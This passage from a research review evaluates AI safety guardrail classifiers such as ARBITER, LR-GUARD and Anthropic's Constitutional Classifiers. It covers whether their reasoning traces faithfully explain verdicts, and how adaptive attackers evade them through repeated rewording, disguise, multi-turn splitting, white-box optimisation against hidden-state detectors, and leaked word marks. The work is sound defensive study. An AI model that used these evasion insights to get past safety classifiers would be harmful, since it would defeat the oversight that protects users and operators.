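The exact values of λ seem to matter little. Islam and colleagues varied them one at a time on development data from AEGIS2.0, and the F1 stayed between 87.0 and 88.7. Setting every λ to 1 gave an F1 of 88.1, compared with 87.9 for ARBITER's own settings.

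ARBITER's loss has one more term, with a weight of 0.2, which should keep the deliberation in line with the correct label. It compares the average hidden vector of the deliberation with those of the two hypotheses. If s_safe and s_unsafe are the two cosine similarities and s_y is the one for the correct label, the main part of the term is

−log [exp(s_y) / (exp(s_safe) + exp(s_unsafe))].

This acts directly on vectors and only indirectly on words, so the deliberation can move closer to the right hypothesis by this measure even if its text still supports the wrong one.

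### What reasoning adds to accuracy

ARBITER's in-domain F1 is 87.2 on AEGIS2.0, 89.1 on WildGuardMix and 82.3 on ToxicChat. Its average over all nine combinations of training and test set is 79.6, compared with 76.9 for LEG large. Islam and colleagues report that it beats every guard trained on the same data in five of the six out-of-domain tests, but they list no ToxicChat scores for WildGuard or AegisGuard. *OpenGuardrails* gives ToxicChat scores of 70.8 for WildGuard and 75.6 for NemoGuard, which is probably the released version of AegisGuard. ARBITER scores lower when trained on the same data as each (68.0 and 71.8), so with these results included it would lead in only three of the six tests.

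Islam and colleagues trained the same base model in five ways to find out what the reasoning contributes. The table shows the F1 for each version's verdicts, where "simple reasoning" means a trace without the two hypotheses.

| Trained on → tested on | No reasoning, ordinary loss | Simple reasoning, ordinary loss | Two hypotheses, ordinary loss | Simple reasoning, ARBITER's loss | Two hypotheses, ARBITER's loss |
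|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS2.0 → AEGIS2.0 | 83.9 | 83.6 | 77.8 | 86.8 | 87.1 |
| AEGIS2.0 → WildGuardMix | 82.8 | 79.8 | 81.6 | 83.3 | 84.4 |
| AEGIS2.0 → ToxicChat | 71.5 | 58.7 | 68.6 | 70.4 | 71.9 |
| WildGuardMix → AEGIS2.0 | 81.7 | 81.0 | 80.3 | 81.8 | 81.9 |
| WildGuardMix → WildGuardMix | 88.0 | 87.4 | 84.0 | 89.2 | 88.9 |
| WildGuardMix → ToxicChat | 71.9 | 67.4 | 49.9 | 65.9 | 68.8 |
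| ToxicChat → AEGIS2.0 | 73.7 | 47.0 | 71.6 | 75.8 | 80.1 |
| ToxicChat → WildGuardMix | 70.3 | 70.1 | 76.0 | 73.5 | 73.9 |
| ToxicChat → ToxicChat | 81.3 | 52.6 | 70.8 | 83.3 | 82.2 |
| Average | 78.3 | 69.7 | 73.4 | 78.9 | 79.9 |

With the ordinary training loss, adding reasoning lowered the score in 17 of 18 comparisons. The largest drop was for the guard trained and tested on ToxicChat, whose score fell from 81.3 to 52.6 with simple reasoning. Scores recover with ARBITER's loss, and the full method averages 1.5 points above the guard without reasoning.

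Reasoning may not be responsible for those 1.5 points. The experiment did not include a guard trained with ARBITER's loss but without reasoning, although one could be trained. That guard would still generate a label, phrases and formatting, and the loss would raise the label's share of the weight from about 5% to nearly half. If it also scored about 80, the reasoning would contribute nothing to accuracy.

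Much of ARBITER's lead over LEG also comes from its base model. Trained without reasoning and with the ordinary loss, the base model already beats LEG large by 1.5 points on average. When marked words are scored against GPT-4o-mini's labels, LEG large averages 64.5, the base model without reasoning 68.9 and full ARBITER 70.7, so most of that improvement comes from a larger model rather than the reasoning.

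Na (2026) makes a cleaner comparison in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*. Na trained a Llama model with 1.24 billion parameters on GuardReasoner's data, once with the reasoning traces and once with only the labels, keeping everything else the same. The average F1 over prompts, responses and refusals was 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without. On T5, an older and smaller model, reasoning lowered the score from 80.0 to 73.0. An encoder with 395 million parameters, trained on the same labels, reached 82.9.

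Na concludes that reasoning brings no measurable gain at either 1.24 or 3 billion parameters, but the paper gives no label-only result for the 3-billion-parameter model. Most test items come from datasets that also supplied GuardReasoner's training data. If reasoning mainly helps with unfamiliar prompts, as NVIDIA's study suggests, this test would largely miss the benefit.

### Do traces show what the verdict depended on?

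*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) found that written reasoning can look plausible without reflecting the real basis of a model's answer. Chen and colleagues, cited in *Mind the GAP* (2026), later found that written reasoning mentioned a hint in fewer than 20% of the cases in which the model had used it. Similarly, a guardrail could flag every role-play without ever mentioning the role-play in its reasoning.

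Na ran two tests of whether a guard model's written reasoning determines its verdict. In the first, regenerating the reasoning several times and taking a majority vote changed the verdict on only 5.08% of inputs. For the second, Na trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the guard's hidden state, on states from the end of the reasoning. The probe put the probability of "harmful" at about 0.67 at both the start and the end of the reasoning. Na infers that the guard decides first and then writes a justification.

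The evidence points that way, but it doesn't settle the matter. A guard that relied on its reasoning would also reach the same verdict every time on easy prompts. The majority vote also hides some changes. If each new trace had a 20% chance of reversing the verdict, a majority of five would reverse it only about 6% of the time. The probe shows that the guard already has information about the verdict when it starts writing, but not that a different trace would leave the verdict unchanged. A more direct test would replace the trace with one supporting the opposite verdict. If the verdict stayed the same, the guard would not be relying on the text.

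A guard's reasoning sometimes contradicts its verdict. In *ConsisGuard*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) describe guards that identify a harmful request in their reasoning but label it safe, and others that describe a harmless request but label it unsafe. They used language models to score how well the reasoning applies the safety policy and how well the verdict follows from the reasoning, then trained a guard to do better on both. This raised the average score for prompts from 8.4 to 9.4. Standard training on preferred and rejected answers raised the score more, to 9.7, but produced slightly less accurate verdicts (an average F1 of 80.7 against 81.6).

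Training for consistency can therefore improve the traces more than the verdicts. It also doesn't guarantee that the traces are faithful, because a justification written to fit a finished decision would score perfectly on consistency. A mismatch between trace and verdict is still a useful warning, since less consistent examples also had less accurate verdicts in Wang and colleagues' results. An operator could send mismatches to a human reviewer.

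Mismatches are common in ARBITER. Two annotators read its traces for 200 prompts from AEGIS2.0, half of them unsafe. In about 15% of cases, the deliberation did not agree with the final label. The winner matched the final label 99.5% of the time, so nearly all the mismatches arose between the deliberation and the choice of winner.

Some of these deliberations may have reached the 40-token limit before a conclusion, which would be harmless. Islam and colleagues don't separate unfinished deliberations from those that argue for the opposite verdict. But ARBITER's error rates on AEGIS2.0 imply that about 86% of its verdicts on such a sample are correct, while only about 80% of the deliberations reached the correct decision. The verdict must therefore depend on something besides the deliberation's stated conclusion. ARBITER may have learned this from training examples in which the label contradicts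 the deliberation. This makes it more accurate, but it also makes its reasoning a less reliable explanation of the verdict.

One practical advantage of marked words is that anyone can delete a cited phrase from the prompt and measure the effect, as Islam and colleagues did for ARBITER's phrases. Deleting a sentence from a reasoning trace tests only whether the guard used that sentence, and the trace may omit other parts of the prompt that influenced the verdict.

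Written explanations are not reliably better at pointing to evidence either. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark of prompts, reasoning traces and responses in English and Chinese, requires guards to extract the passages that support their verdicts. Only three of the guards it tested give explanations, and all three scored low against the reference passages. These scores measure only plausibility.

### The cost of writing it out

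Islam and colleagues report that ARBITER takes 0.66 seconds per prompt on an H100, compared with 0.07 seconds for a guard that doesn't reason. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, by the same three researchers, reports that ARBITER takes 9.8 seconds when it handles one prompt at a time and 0.664 seconds per prompt in batches of 50. The two papers' figures match to the millisecond, so the 0.66 seconds in the first paper is almost certainly an average over a batch. A batch of 50 would take about 33 seconds, and every user with a prompt in it might have to wait that long.

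The software probably causes much of this delay. ARBITER takes about 9.4 seconds to reach its winner, and its hypotheses and deliberation have at most 88 tokens. That is more than 100 milliseconds per token, while the minimum for a model of this size on an H100 is about 5. Faster serving software might bring ARBITER below one second per prompt, but it would still be many times slower than LEG. Shorter reasoning also helps. In NVIDIA's study, limiting the reasoning to one sentence cut the extra time per prompt from 171% to 35%.

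Reasoning can also make it harder to choose a threshold. Once a guard has written a trace that ends in a decision, it gives its verdict a probability close to 0 or 1, so clear and doubtful cases get similar scores. Na found that at a false-positive rate of 1%, the encoder trained on labels caught 44.8% of the harmful items, while the reasoning guard caught 10.1%.

### LR-GUARD replaces the text with 32 learned tokens

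LR-GUARD is an attempt to keep ARBITER's reasoning without the delay. It adds 32 special tokens after the prompt: 8 for the safe hypothesis, 8 for the unsafe hypothesis and 16 for the deliberation. Each token has a learned starting vector and doesn't stand for a word. The model processes all 32 in the same pass as the prompt instead of generating them one by one. Later tokens can use information from earlier ones, which preserves the order of the three stages. The model then generates the winner, the label and the cited phrases.

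ARBITER is LR-GUARD's teacher. For each stage, training adds 1 − cos(h, z) to the loss, where h is the average hidden vector of ARBITER's text and z is the average vector at LR-GUARD's special tokens. LR-GUARD also learns from ARBITER's probabilities for the final label and from the correct labels. When ARBITER's verdict is wrong, training leaves out its deliberation and label probabilities and gives the two hypotheses a quarter of their usual weight.

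LR-GUARD consists of a frozen language model and two adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters. The guard adapter produces the verdict. The reconstruction adapter is normally off, but an operator can switch it on after the verdict to produce a readable trace.

LR-GUARD's verdicts are about as accurate as ARBITER's, with an average F1 of 79.8 against 79.6 over the nine combinations of training and test set. On single prompts, LR-GUARD takes 0.51 seconds to produce the label and cited phrases, which makes it 19 times as fast as ARBITER. If it stops at the winner, it takes 0.07 seconds. Rebuilding the trace adds about 2.3 seconds, while ARBITER takes over 9 seconds to write text of similar length with the same base model. LR-GUARD may save some of that time by rebuilding the three stages in parallel, but the difference also suggests that ARBITER's code is slow, which would inflate the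 19-fold figure.

Two other recent guards, CoLaGuard (Sai, Wen and Chen, 2026) and LatentGuard (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), also reason in hidden vectors. Both build on GuardReasoner's training traces and compute each hidden reasoning state from the one before. The table gives the figures for the 8-billion-parameter versions, as reported in the LR-GUARD paper.

| | WildGuardMix F1 | ToxicChat F1 | Time per prompt | Speed-up over its own reasoning baseline | Readable reasoning |
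|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLaGuard | 89.4 | 75.3 | 342 ms | 12.9 times | none |
| LatentGuard | 88.3 | 81.2 | 89 ms, in batches of 8 | 8.9 times | short summary on request |
| LR-GUARD, winner only | 88.9 | 83.7 | 70 ms singly, 25 ms in batches of 50 | 133 times singly, 23 times in batches | rebuilt trace on request |

All three guards are about equally accurate on WildGuardMix. LR-GUARD leads on ToxicChat, but that score comes from a version trained only on ToxicChat, while the other two guards each use one model trained on several datasets. The speed-ups aren't comparable either, because each is measured against a different baseline and LR-GUARD's baseline is unusually slow.

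### What LR-GUARD's rebuilt reasoning explains

The rebuilt traces resemble ARBITER's, with an average semantic similarity between 0.83 and 0.89 on a scale from −1 to 1. One annotator also compared them on 100 prompts from WildGuardMix. The unsafe hypothesis kept its meaning in 95% of cases, the safe hypothesis in 89% and the deliberation in 84%, but all three kept their meaning in only 72%. The rebuilt deliberation agreed with LR-GUARD's verdict in 85% of cases, so, like ARBITER's own deliberations, it doesn't always match the verdict it accompanies.

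Even a perfect match would not make the text an explanation of LR-GUARD's verdict. The reconstruction adapter learned to produce what ARBITER wrote about a prompt, and ARBITER is a different guard that may reach its verdict in a different way. The adapter writes only after LR-GUARD has decided, so its text never affects the decision. It also receives the whole prompt, so it could write a convincing trace without using the 32 tokens. Removing those tokens and measuring how much the similarity falls would show whether it uses them.

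Islam, Alam and Surdeanu tested whether the verdict uses the tokens. At every layer of the model, they replaced one prompt's hidden vectors at all 32 positions with those from another prompt of similar length that LR-GUARD had classified correctly. When the two prompts had the same correct label, LR-GUARD's confidence in that label rose on average. When the labels differed, its confidence generally fell.

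This is good evidence that the 32 positions carry information that influences the verdict, which is more than ARBITER shows for its written deliberation. But the information could be as simple as "safe" or "unsafe". A guard that had already reached its verdict and merely stored it in those positions would pass the same test. Because the experiment swaps all 32 tokens at once, it also can't show that the three groups have different functions.

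A more informative version would swap only some of the special tokens between two unsafe prompts about different harms, such as fraud and violence. If the tokens hold an analysis of the prompt, the rebuilt text and cited phrases should shift towards the other prompt's topic while the verdict stays "unsafe". If neither shifts, the tokens probably hold little more than the verdict, and the readable trace comes mostly from rereading the prompt.

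## How well do prompt classifiers withstand deliberate evasion?

Islam and Surdeanu did not test LEG against people who reword unsafe prompts to get them past a filter. Its successors ARBITER and LR-GUARD each catch more than 96% of the jailbreaks in a public test set. But the people who built that set also produced much of the two guards' training data, using the same method, and the test prompts don't change in response to the guardrail. The best evidence that classifiers can hold off determined attackers comes from Anthropic, whose classifiers also check the language model's answers.

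### Fixed test sets and attackers who adapt

A fixed test set measures how many of a given list of unsafe prompts a guardrail catches. The list may include jailbreaks, but people usually wrote those to fool some other system. Prompts whose style or language differs from the training data make the test harder, but they are not chosen to exploit this guardrail's weaknesses. An adaptive attacker searches for those weaknesses by trying a prompt, seeing whether it gets through and changing the next one accordingly.

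A fixed test estimates the share of unsafe prompts that a guardrail flags. An adaptive attacker can keep rewording a prompt and needs only one version that works, so the relevant measure is the share of unsafe prompts for which the guardrail flags every rewording that would still get a useful answer. That share can be close to zero even if the guardrail catches 96% of a fixed set.

Repeated attempts are a problem even without any learning. Suppose that a guardrail misses 3.85% of unsafe prompts and that each new wording of a request has the same independent chance of getting through. The chance that at least one of k wordings succeeds is

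1 − 0.9615^k,

which is about 51% after 18 attempts and 98% after 100. Real attempts aren't independent. The guardrail may catch some requests in any wording, while an attacker who learns from refusals will do better than chance. An operator can also suspend accounts that keep triggering the guardrail, which no benchmark takes into account.

Disguising a request can also make the model's answer worse. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that two kinds of disguise lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions from 74.2% to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. A good test of evasion therefore checks both whether the guardrail detected the attack and whether the attacker got a useful answer.

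### How far WildJailbreak is from the training data

Islam and colleagues tested the WildGuardMix-trained ARBITER model on WildJailbreak, a dataset from *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) by Jiang, Rao and colleagues. Islam and colleagues call this an out-of-domain test, as does the LR-GUARD paper.

WildJailbreak is not a fully independent test of guardrails trained on WildGuardMix. *The Ai2 Safety Toolkit* (Dziri, 2024) reports that the Allen Institute made WildJailbreak with a framework called WildTeaming. Rao and colleagues used the same framework to turn tactics from real chats into the jailbreak-style prompts that make up nearly half of WildGuardMix's training items. The two datasets share several creators and probably draw on the same pool of tactics. Even if no prompt appears in both, a guardrail trained on WildGuardMix was trained on thousands of prompts in this style. The shared method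 probably matters, since removing the jailbreak-style prompts from WildGuard's training data lowered its performance far more on test prompts from the same pipeline than on public benchmarks.

The table below shows results on WildJailbreak. The false-positive rate for LR-GUARD is calculated from its recall and F1, and the last row shows the score of a filter that flags every prompt.

| | Unsafe prompts caught | Safe prompts flagged | Unsafe F1 |
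|---|---|---|---|
| AprielGuard | 96% | 31% | 96 |
| ARBITER | 96.2% | 7.6% | 97.6 |
| LR-GUARD | 96.7% | about 9% | 97.9 |
| Flag every prompt | 100% | 100% | 95 |

ARBITER's figures are consistent with a test set of 2,000 unsafe and 210 safe prompts. With so few safe prompts, a filter that flags everything gets an F1 of 95, so the false-positive rate is more informative than F1. AprielGuard caught as many jailbreaks as ARBITER but flagged four times as many safe prompts. LR-GUARD caught 11 more unsafe prompts than ARBITER and flagged about three more safe ones, but both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

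WildJailbreak also seems easier than the in-domain WildGuardMix test set, where the same ARBITER model catches only 86.3% of the unsafe prompts. Neither paper tested the base model on WildJailbreak without reasoning, so we can't tell whether weighing a safe and an unsafe reading of a prompt helps against jailbreaks.

### New prompts, other languages and long conversations

Guardrails can lose much of their accuracy on jailbreaks that are new to them. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Qwen3Guard-8B, which had the best overall score, correctly classified 91.0% of prompts from public benchmarks but only 33.8% of newly written ones. The accuracy of IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 fell by only 6.5 percentage points. Qwen3Guard may have been trained on prompts like the public ones, or the new prompts may be harder. The new prompts make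 up only about a tenth of the 1,445 tested, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. They are also a fixed list, so an attacker who adapts could evade the guardrails more often.

A change of language can have a similar effect. LEG learned from English prompts, and its encoder is the English version of DeBERTa-v3, so its benchmark scores don't measure how well it handles requests in other languages. Training data can improve performance in other languages, as DuoGuard's synthetic prompts did in French, Spanish and German. However, Deng and colleagues tested DuoGuard on ordinary prompts, not on attempts to evade it.

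Most prompt classifiers also classify one message at a time, but a user can spread a harmful request over several messages that each look harmless. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that classifies whole conversations. The simple way to do this, joining all the messages into one text, takes a lot of computation because an encoder compares every token with every other. For 24 messages of 256 tokens, that is 6,144², or about 38 million, comparisons per layer.

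Their detector encodes each message separately into one summary vector, which takes 24 × 256², or about 1.6 million, comparisons per layer. A second, smaller network compares the summaries to find patterns such as gradual escalation. It can also compare the 24 summaries, plus one vector for the whole conversation, with individual tokens in any message, which adds only 25 × 6,144, or about 150,000, comparisons per layer.

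Hu and colleagues, who work for the security company Zscaler, trained a jailbreak detector and tested it on 14,038 conversations. It had a recall of 92.1% and a precision of 95.9%, for an F1 of 93.9. Claude Opus 4.7, a general language model, had an F1 about 7 points lower and roughly twice the false-positive rate. The researchers used each source dataset's own definition of a jailbreak. Some datasets count any attempt, and others count only conversations in which the assistant gave a harmful answer. A score for attempts would be more useful to operators, who need a warning before the harmful answer.

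### When the attacker knows the detector

In none of these tests could the attacker adapt prompts to the classifier. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) allowed this in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, where they tested detectors that use the protected model's internal signals, such as its hidden vectors. They assumed the worst case, in which the attacker knows the model and the detector completely and optimises each prompt against both.

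They first set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 5% of ordinary safe prompts. They then calculated how often an attack both drew a harmful answer and escaped detection:

evasion success = attack success × (1 − detection rate).

For a detector called HiddenDetect, evasion success was 78% on Llama 2 and 90% on Vicuna, two open language models from 2023. Attacks on Llama 2 succeeded 81% of the time, so HiddenDetect caught only about 4% of them. (Multiplying the two rates assumes that detection is equally likely for successful and failed attacks, but at a detection rate this low the assumption makes little difference.)

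Zhang and colleagues also found that existing detectors flag too many harmless prompts that contain alarming words. The threshold affects both how many harmless prompts a detector flags and how many unsafe ones it misses, so reporting only one of these error rates can make almost any detector look good.

The detector MTK compares each prompt with a stored set of safe prompts and tracks how its nearest neighbours change from layer to layer. On Llama 2, MTK caught 95% of jailbreaks while flagging 5% of ordinary safe prompts and 2% of safe prompts containing alarming words. On Vicuna, it caught 85% of jailbreaks when the attacker knew about MTK and tried to evade it. This is promising, but MTK's developers also designed the attack, and an outside team might find a better one. MTK also needs the protected model's hidden vectors, so an operator who rents a model over the internet can't use it.

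We can't apply these percentages to LEG, which reads only the prompt. Zhang and colleagues didn't run this test on Llama Guard or Anthropic's classifiers either, and marked adaptive attacks as "not applicable" for both. But anyone can download LEG, so for an operator who uses the released version, it is realistic to assume that an attacker knows the classifier completely.

### Cleaner text and harder training prompts

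Text normalisation, the defence that needs the least computation, puts a prompt into a standard form before the classifier processes it. A program can replace unusual characters with their ordinary equivalents, remove invisible ones and undo common encodings. Restoring the usual spelling gives LEG's encoder the token it was trained on. Normalisation takes almost no time, but it can damage legitimate text such as code or names in other scripts, and it has no effect on a request in plain but indirect language. Neither the LEG paper nor the ARBITER paper measures how much it would help.

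Other defences make several slightly altered copies of the prompt and check whether the output stays the same. In their overview of existing methods, Zhang and colleagues credit two of these defences with resisting adaptive attacks, but not with avoiding false alarms on harmless prompts that contain alarming words. Each copy also requires another run of the model.

In adversarial training, developers expand the training data with prompts that the current classifier tends to misclassify. Ilin and colleagues trained their classifier on 10,000 prompts from their tuned generator, with mixed results. F1 rose from 83.9 to 87.4 on HarmBench and from 59.5 to 61.5 on OpenAI's moderation benchmark, but fell by 11 points on ToxicChat. HarmBench contains only unsafe prompts, so the F1 gain there means recall rose from about 72% to 78%. In a separate experiment, removing suspected errors from the original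 training data raised recall on HarmBench from about 73% to 98%.

Ilin and colleagues write that their framework makes the classifier more resilient to adversarial attacks, but they evaluated it only on fixed test sets. Their generator produced difficult prompts for an earlier version of the classifier, whereas a new attacker would look for weaknesses in the final one. To test the claim, someone would have to attack the classifier with equal effort before and after the extra training.

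### Constitutional Classifiers

A guardrail that reads only the prompt can miss harmful requests that look harmless until the language model starts to answer them. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) therefore used one classifier to check the prompts sent to Anthropic's language model and another to check its answers.

Constitutional classifiers are named after a "constitution", a list of rules that describe permitted and forbidden content. For chemical weapons, permitted content includes explanations of school chemistry, and forbidden content includes instructions for purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training wrote requests and answers for each category. Sharma and colleagues then had these examples translated, paraphrased and combined with known jailbreak techniques, and used another language model to invent new attacks. They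 added harmless requests from contractors to reduce false alarms. To cover a new kind of harm, Anthropic can change the rules and generate new data.

The classifier for answers has to work while the language model is still writing. After every token, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If y is the label of a complete answer with T tokens, its training loss is

λ × L_text + Σ_t CE(y, p_t), for t from 1 to T,

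where p_t is the estimate after t tokens, CE is the cross-entropy and L_text is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token. The sum rewards the classifier for recognising a harmful answer early. When the estimate passes a threshold, the software stops the answer.

Anthropic tested a prototype by inviting 405 people to find a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most questions in a domain. Participants tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model gives, and nobody got more than six answers as detailed as the unprotected model's. One report seemed to succeed, but the cause was a software fault that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had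 triggered.

The prototype refused far too many harmless requests, so Sharma and colleagues trained a second version with smaller classifiers. This version refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts held out from training, compared with 14% for the language model alone. It raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computing. The 3,000 hours of attacks were on the prototype, so the evidence for the version with a tolerable refusal rate comes from automated tests.

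### The 2026 successor

People later found ways past the 2025 design, partly because its second classifier judged answers without the request. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the classifier for requests with an "exchange classifier", which checks the request first and then checks the answer together with it. In later versions, they reduced the compute needed by running a lightweight classifier on everything and a more compute-intensive one only on what the lightweight one flagged.

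The table shows what paid attackers found. A serious failure means that a single strategy got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model.

| | Serious failures | Queries by attackers | Failures per million queries | Computing cost (2025 design = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 13 | 695,000 | 19 | 1 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 9 | 1.5 |
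| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 9 | about 0.3 |

The exchange classifier's failure rate was half that of the 2025 design, but two failures are too few to establish an improvement. At the older rate, 226,000 queries would have produced about four failures, and chance alone would give two or fewer about a fifth of the time. Together, the two newer systems had seven failures where the older rate predicts about 15, which is better evidence of an improvement. The comparison is imperfect because the two-stage test used different questions and rewards. Experts outside the reward programme also found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, though this took a lot of effort and automated tools.

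In the two-stage system, the first classifier uses about a third as much compute per exchange as the second and passes on about 10% of traffic. On average, the system therefore uses about 43% of the compute needed to run the second classifier on every exchange (1/3 + 0.1 ≈ 0.43). The first stage can produce many false alarms without much harm because each one leads only to a second check.

The final version replaces the first stage with a linear probe, which uses hidden vectors that the protected language model already computes. For the vector ψ_t at token t, the probe calculates the score W·ψ_t + b, where W and b are learned. During training, it averages the scores over a window of neighbouring tokens so that one odd token can't make a whole text look harmful. If the probe flags an exchange, the second stage combines the probe with a separate classifier.

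This system uses less than a fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier. If the 2025 design in the table added the 23.7% compute overhead that Sharma and colleagues reported, the new one would add about 1%. In a trial on real traffic, it flagged 0.05% of exchanges. In over 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody found a strategy that got answers to all eight questions in the detail an unprotected model gives. Cunningham and colleagues report that it had the lowest failure rate of all their systems.

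This is strong evidence that classifiers can, with few drawbacks, make universal jailbreaks hard to find, although Anthropic ran the tests itself. The 0.05% rate is an average over all users and could be much higher for biologists, whose legitimate questions resemble the forbidden ones. Secrecy may also be part of the protection. The probe reads internal signals, as did the detectors that failed when Zhang and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge, but outsiders can't see those signals in Anthropic's models.

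The results don't carry over to LEG, which covers many kinds of harm, reads only prompts and hasn't been tested in a comparable way. An operator could use a second classifier alongside LEG to check the model's answers, but would have to measure the combined system's failures and false alarms.

### Do marked words make a classifier harder to evade?

Training a classifier to mark words such as "hack" and "steal" could make it less likely to be misled by the rest of a prompt, because it learns to focus on the harmful part. The training could also make it rely too heavily on a few words and miss the same request when it is worded differently.

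Chen, He and colleagues (2022) studied a related question in *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, testing models that, like the design by Lei and colleagues, predict the label only from words they have selected. Such a model can ignore misleading text that someone adds by not selecting it. These models showed some promise of being more robust than standard ones, but they struggled when the selection was sensitive to the position or wording of the added text. Training on words that people had marked didn't always help.

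The study did not cover guardrails, and LEG lacks the feature that gave the study's models an advantage. Its prompt classifier uses a weighted average of all tokens, including those the other layer does not mark. Adding text is also only one way to disguise a request.

Islam and Surdeanu's results don't answer the question either. Joint training helped most when LEG was trained on one of AEGIS2.0 and ToxicChat and tested on the other, which is a shift in style and definition with no attacker involved. Masking a few words changed many of LEG's verdicts, but masking often removes the harm from a prompt, and an attacker has to preserve it. They also didn't mask the same words for the single-task baseline, so we don't know whether the word labels made LEG more dependent on those words.

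There appears to be no study of whether marking words makes a guardrail harder to evade. LEG and its single-task baseline would suit such a study because they share an encoder and training prompts. An experimenter could set both to the same false-positive rate, give attackers the same questions and number of attempts, and count failures per thousand queries. The same comparison would work for ARBITER with and without its written reasoning.

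### What an explanation gives away

A person whose prompt is refused learns more if the operator also shows them the marked words. A safe-or-unsafe verdict carries at most one bit. Labels for each word of a twelve-word prompt can add up to twelve more, but usually add far fewer because most of the labels are easy to guess.

How much an explanation helps an attacker depends on how faithful it is to the classifier's reasoning. If LEG marks "hack" and "steal" only because a person would, the attacker could have guessed those words. If it marks the words the verdict depended on, the attacker learns which ones to try changing. The risk is greatest when those words are unexpected, such as a harmless opening phrase, because the explanation then reveals a flaw the attacker might not have found alone.

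Anthropic treats some details of its classifiers as sensitive, and Sharma and colleagues left out parts of their method to protect the system. Hiding the marks gives little protection to an operator who uses LEG as released, since anyone can run the same model and read them. An operator with a private guardrail can show the marks to reviewers and tell the requester only that the prompt was refused, or which broad policy applied. But someone whose harmless prompt was refused then has less information to help them rephrase it.

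No study of guardrails seems to have measured whether attackers evade a classifier more easily when they can see which words it marks as unsafe. An experiment could show one group of attackers only the verdicts and another group the marked words as well, then compare how many hours each group needs to find a failure. A third group, shown randomly marked words, would show whether the marks reveal anything about the classifier or just encourage people to keep trying.

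## Who uses the explanations, and do they help?

Islam and Surdeanu expect safety reviewers, auditors and domain experts to read LEG's explanations when they check whether a block fits a policy or a law. Developers and the people whose prompts were blocked could use them too. Experiments on similar tasks suggest that detailed explanations can save reviewers a little time, but that explanations can also make people more likely to accept a wrong verdict.

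### Four users and one blocked prompt

A developer wants to find spurious cues, which are features that sway the classifier without making a prompt harmful, so the explanation has to be faithful, even if it looks odd. A reviewer deciding an appeal needs to reach the right decision quickly, which includes noticing when the guardrail is wrong. An auditor checks whether the guardrail applies a written policy consistently. This requires reasons that refer to the policy's rules and that the auditor can count across thousands of decisions. A user whose prompt was blocked wants to know how to rephrase it or whether an appeal is worthwhile.

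Suppose a guardrail blocks "How do I kill a frozen process?", a harmless question about computers. It could explain the block by marking the word "kill", naming the category "violence", or producing a reasoning trace such as "The user wants to kill a victim who is unable to move."

| | Marked word | Category label | Reasoning trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | a suspect word to test in other harmless prompts | which part of the training data to inspect | a possible misreading of "frozen process" |
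| Reviewer | where to look in the prompt | which rule to check | an argument to compare with the prompt |
| Auditor | little from one case, but a pattern over many | how often each rule leads to a block | whether the guardrail applied the rule as written |
| Blocked user | a word to replace, for example with "stop" | what the guardrail suspected, but not why | what to clarify |

The reviewer gains little here, because the mistake is obvious from reading the seven-word prompt. Marked words should help more with long prompts, where they reduce how much the reviewer has to read.

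Only the trace could show the developer how the guardrail misread the question about killing a frozen process, but the trace may not reflect how the guardrail made its decision. A guardrail that flags every prompt containing "kill" and then writes a justification could produce the same trace. A developer who believed it might add training examples about frozen processes, and the guardrail would still block "How do I kill the lights?" A blocked user who sees which word was marked can rephrase the prompt immediately, but so can someone with a harmful request.

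### Moderators who judge hate speech

Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability and Hate Speech*, tested explanations on 25 professional moderators at Snapchat. Each moderator judged 2,400 posts in three blocks of 800. One block had no explanations, and another showed the policy rule that each post supposedly broke. The remaining block had structured explanations, which highlighted phrases in the post and labelled the role of each, such as the target of the attack or a dehumanising comparison. The order of the blocks varied between moderators, and the analysis accounted for post length and each moderator's usual speed.

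Structured explanations saved moderators 1.34 seconds per post (standard error 0.32), or 7.4% of the average 18.14 seconds. That is about 35 minutes in eight hours of judging. Showing the policy rule made no measurable difference to speed, and neither type of explanation changed accuracy significantly.

The benefit varied between moderators. With structured explanations, nine were clearly faster, 13 showed no clear change and three were slower. All three slower moderators had started with the structured block, when they were still getting used to unfamiliar posts. In a survey afterwards, 84% preferred the structured explanations, and 60% said they had used them consistently, compared with 8% for the policy rules.

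A guardrail's category label resembles the policy rule, which most moderators consulted only when in doubt. LEG highlights words without labelling their role, which puts its explanations between the policy rule and highlights with role labels. Calabrese and colleagues didn't test plain highlights, so we can't tell whether moderators gained from the highlighting or from the role labels.

The explanations were also better than any available model could have produced. The best model for structured explanations had an F1 of only 53, so the researchers took the explanations from an annotated dataset. They deliberately attached wrong explanations to a tenth of the posts. The 7.4% therefore shows how much good explanations could save.

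The mix of cases may also differ. Nine in ten posts in the experiment broke the policy, whereas most of the prompts a guardrail flags can be harmless. In the earlier example with 1% unsafe prompts, 495 of the 585 flagged prompts were harmless, so reviewers would mostly have to overturn verdicts. Calabrese and colleagues found no significant change in accuracy on harmless posts or on wrongly explained ones, which is somewhat reassuring.

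### When explanations make people accept mistakes

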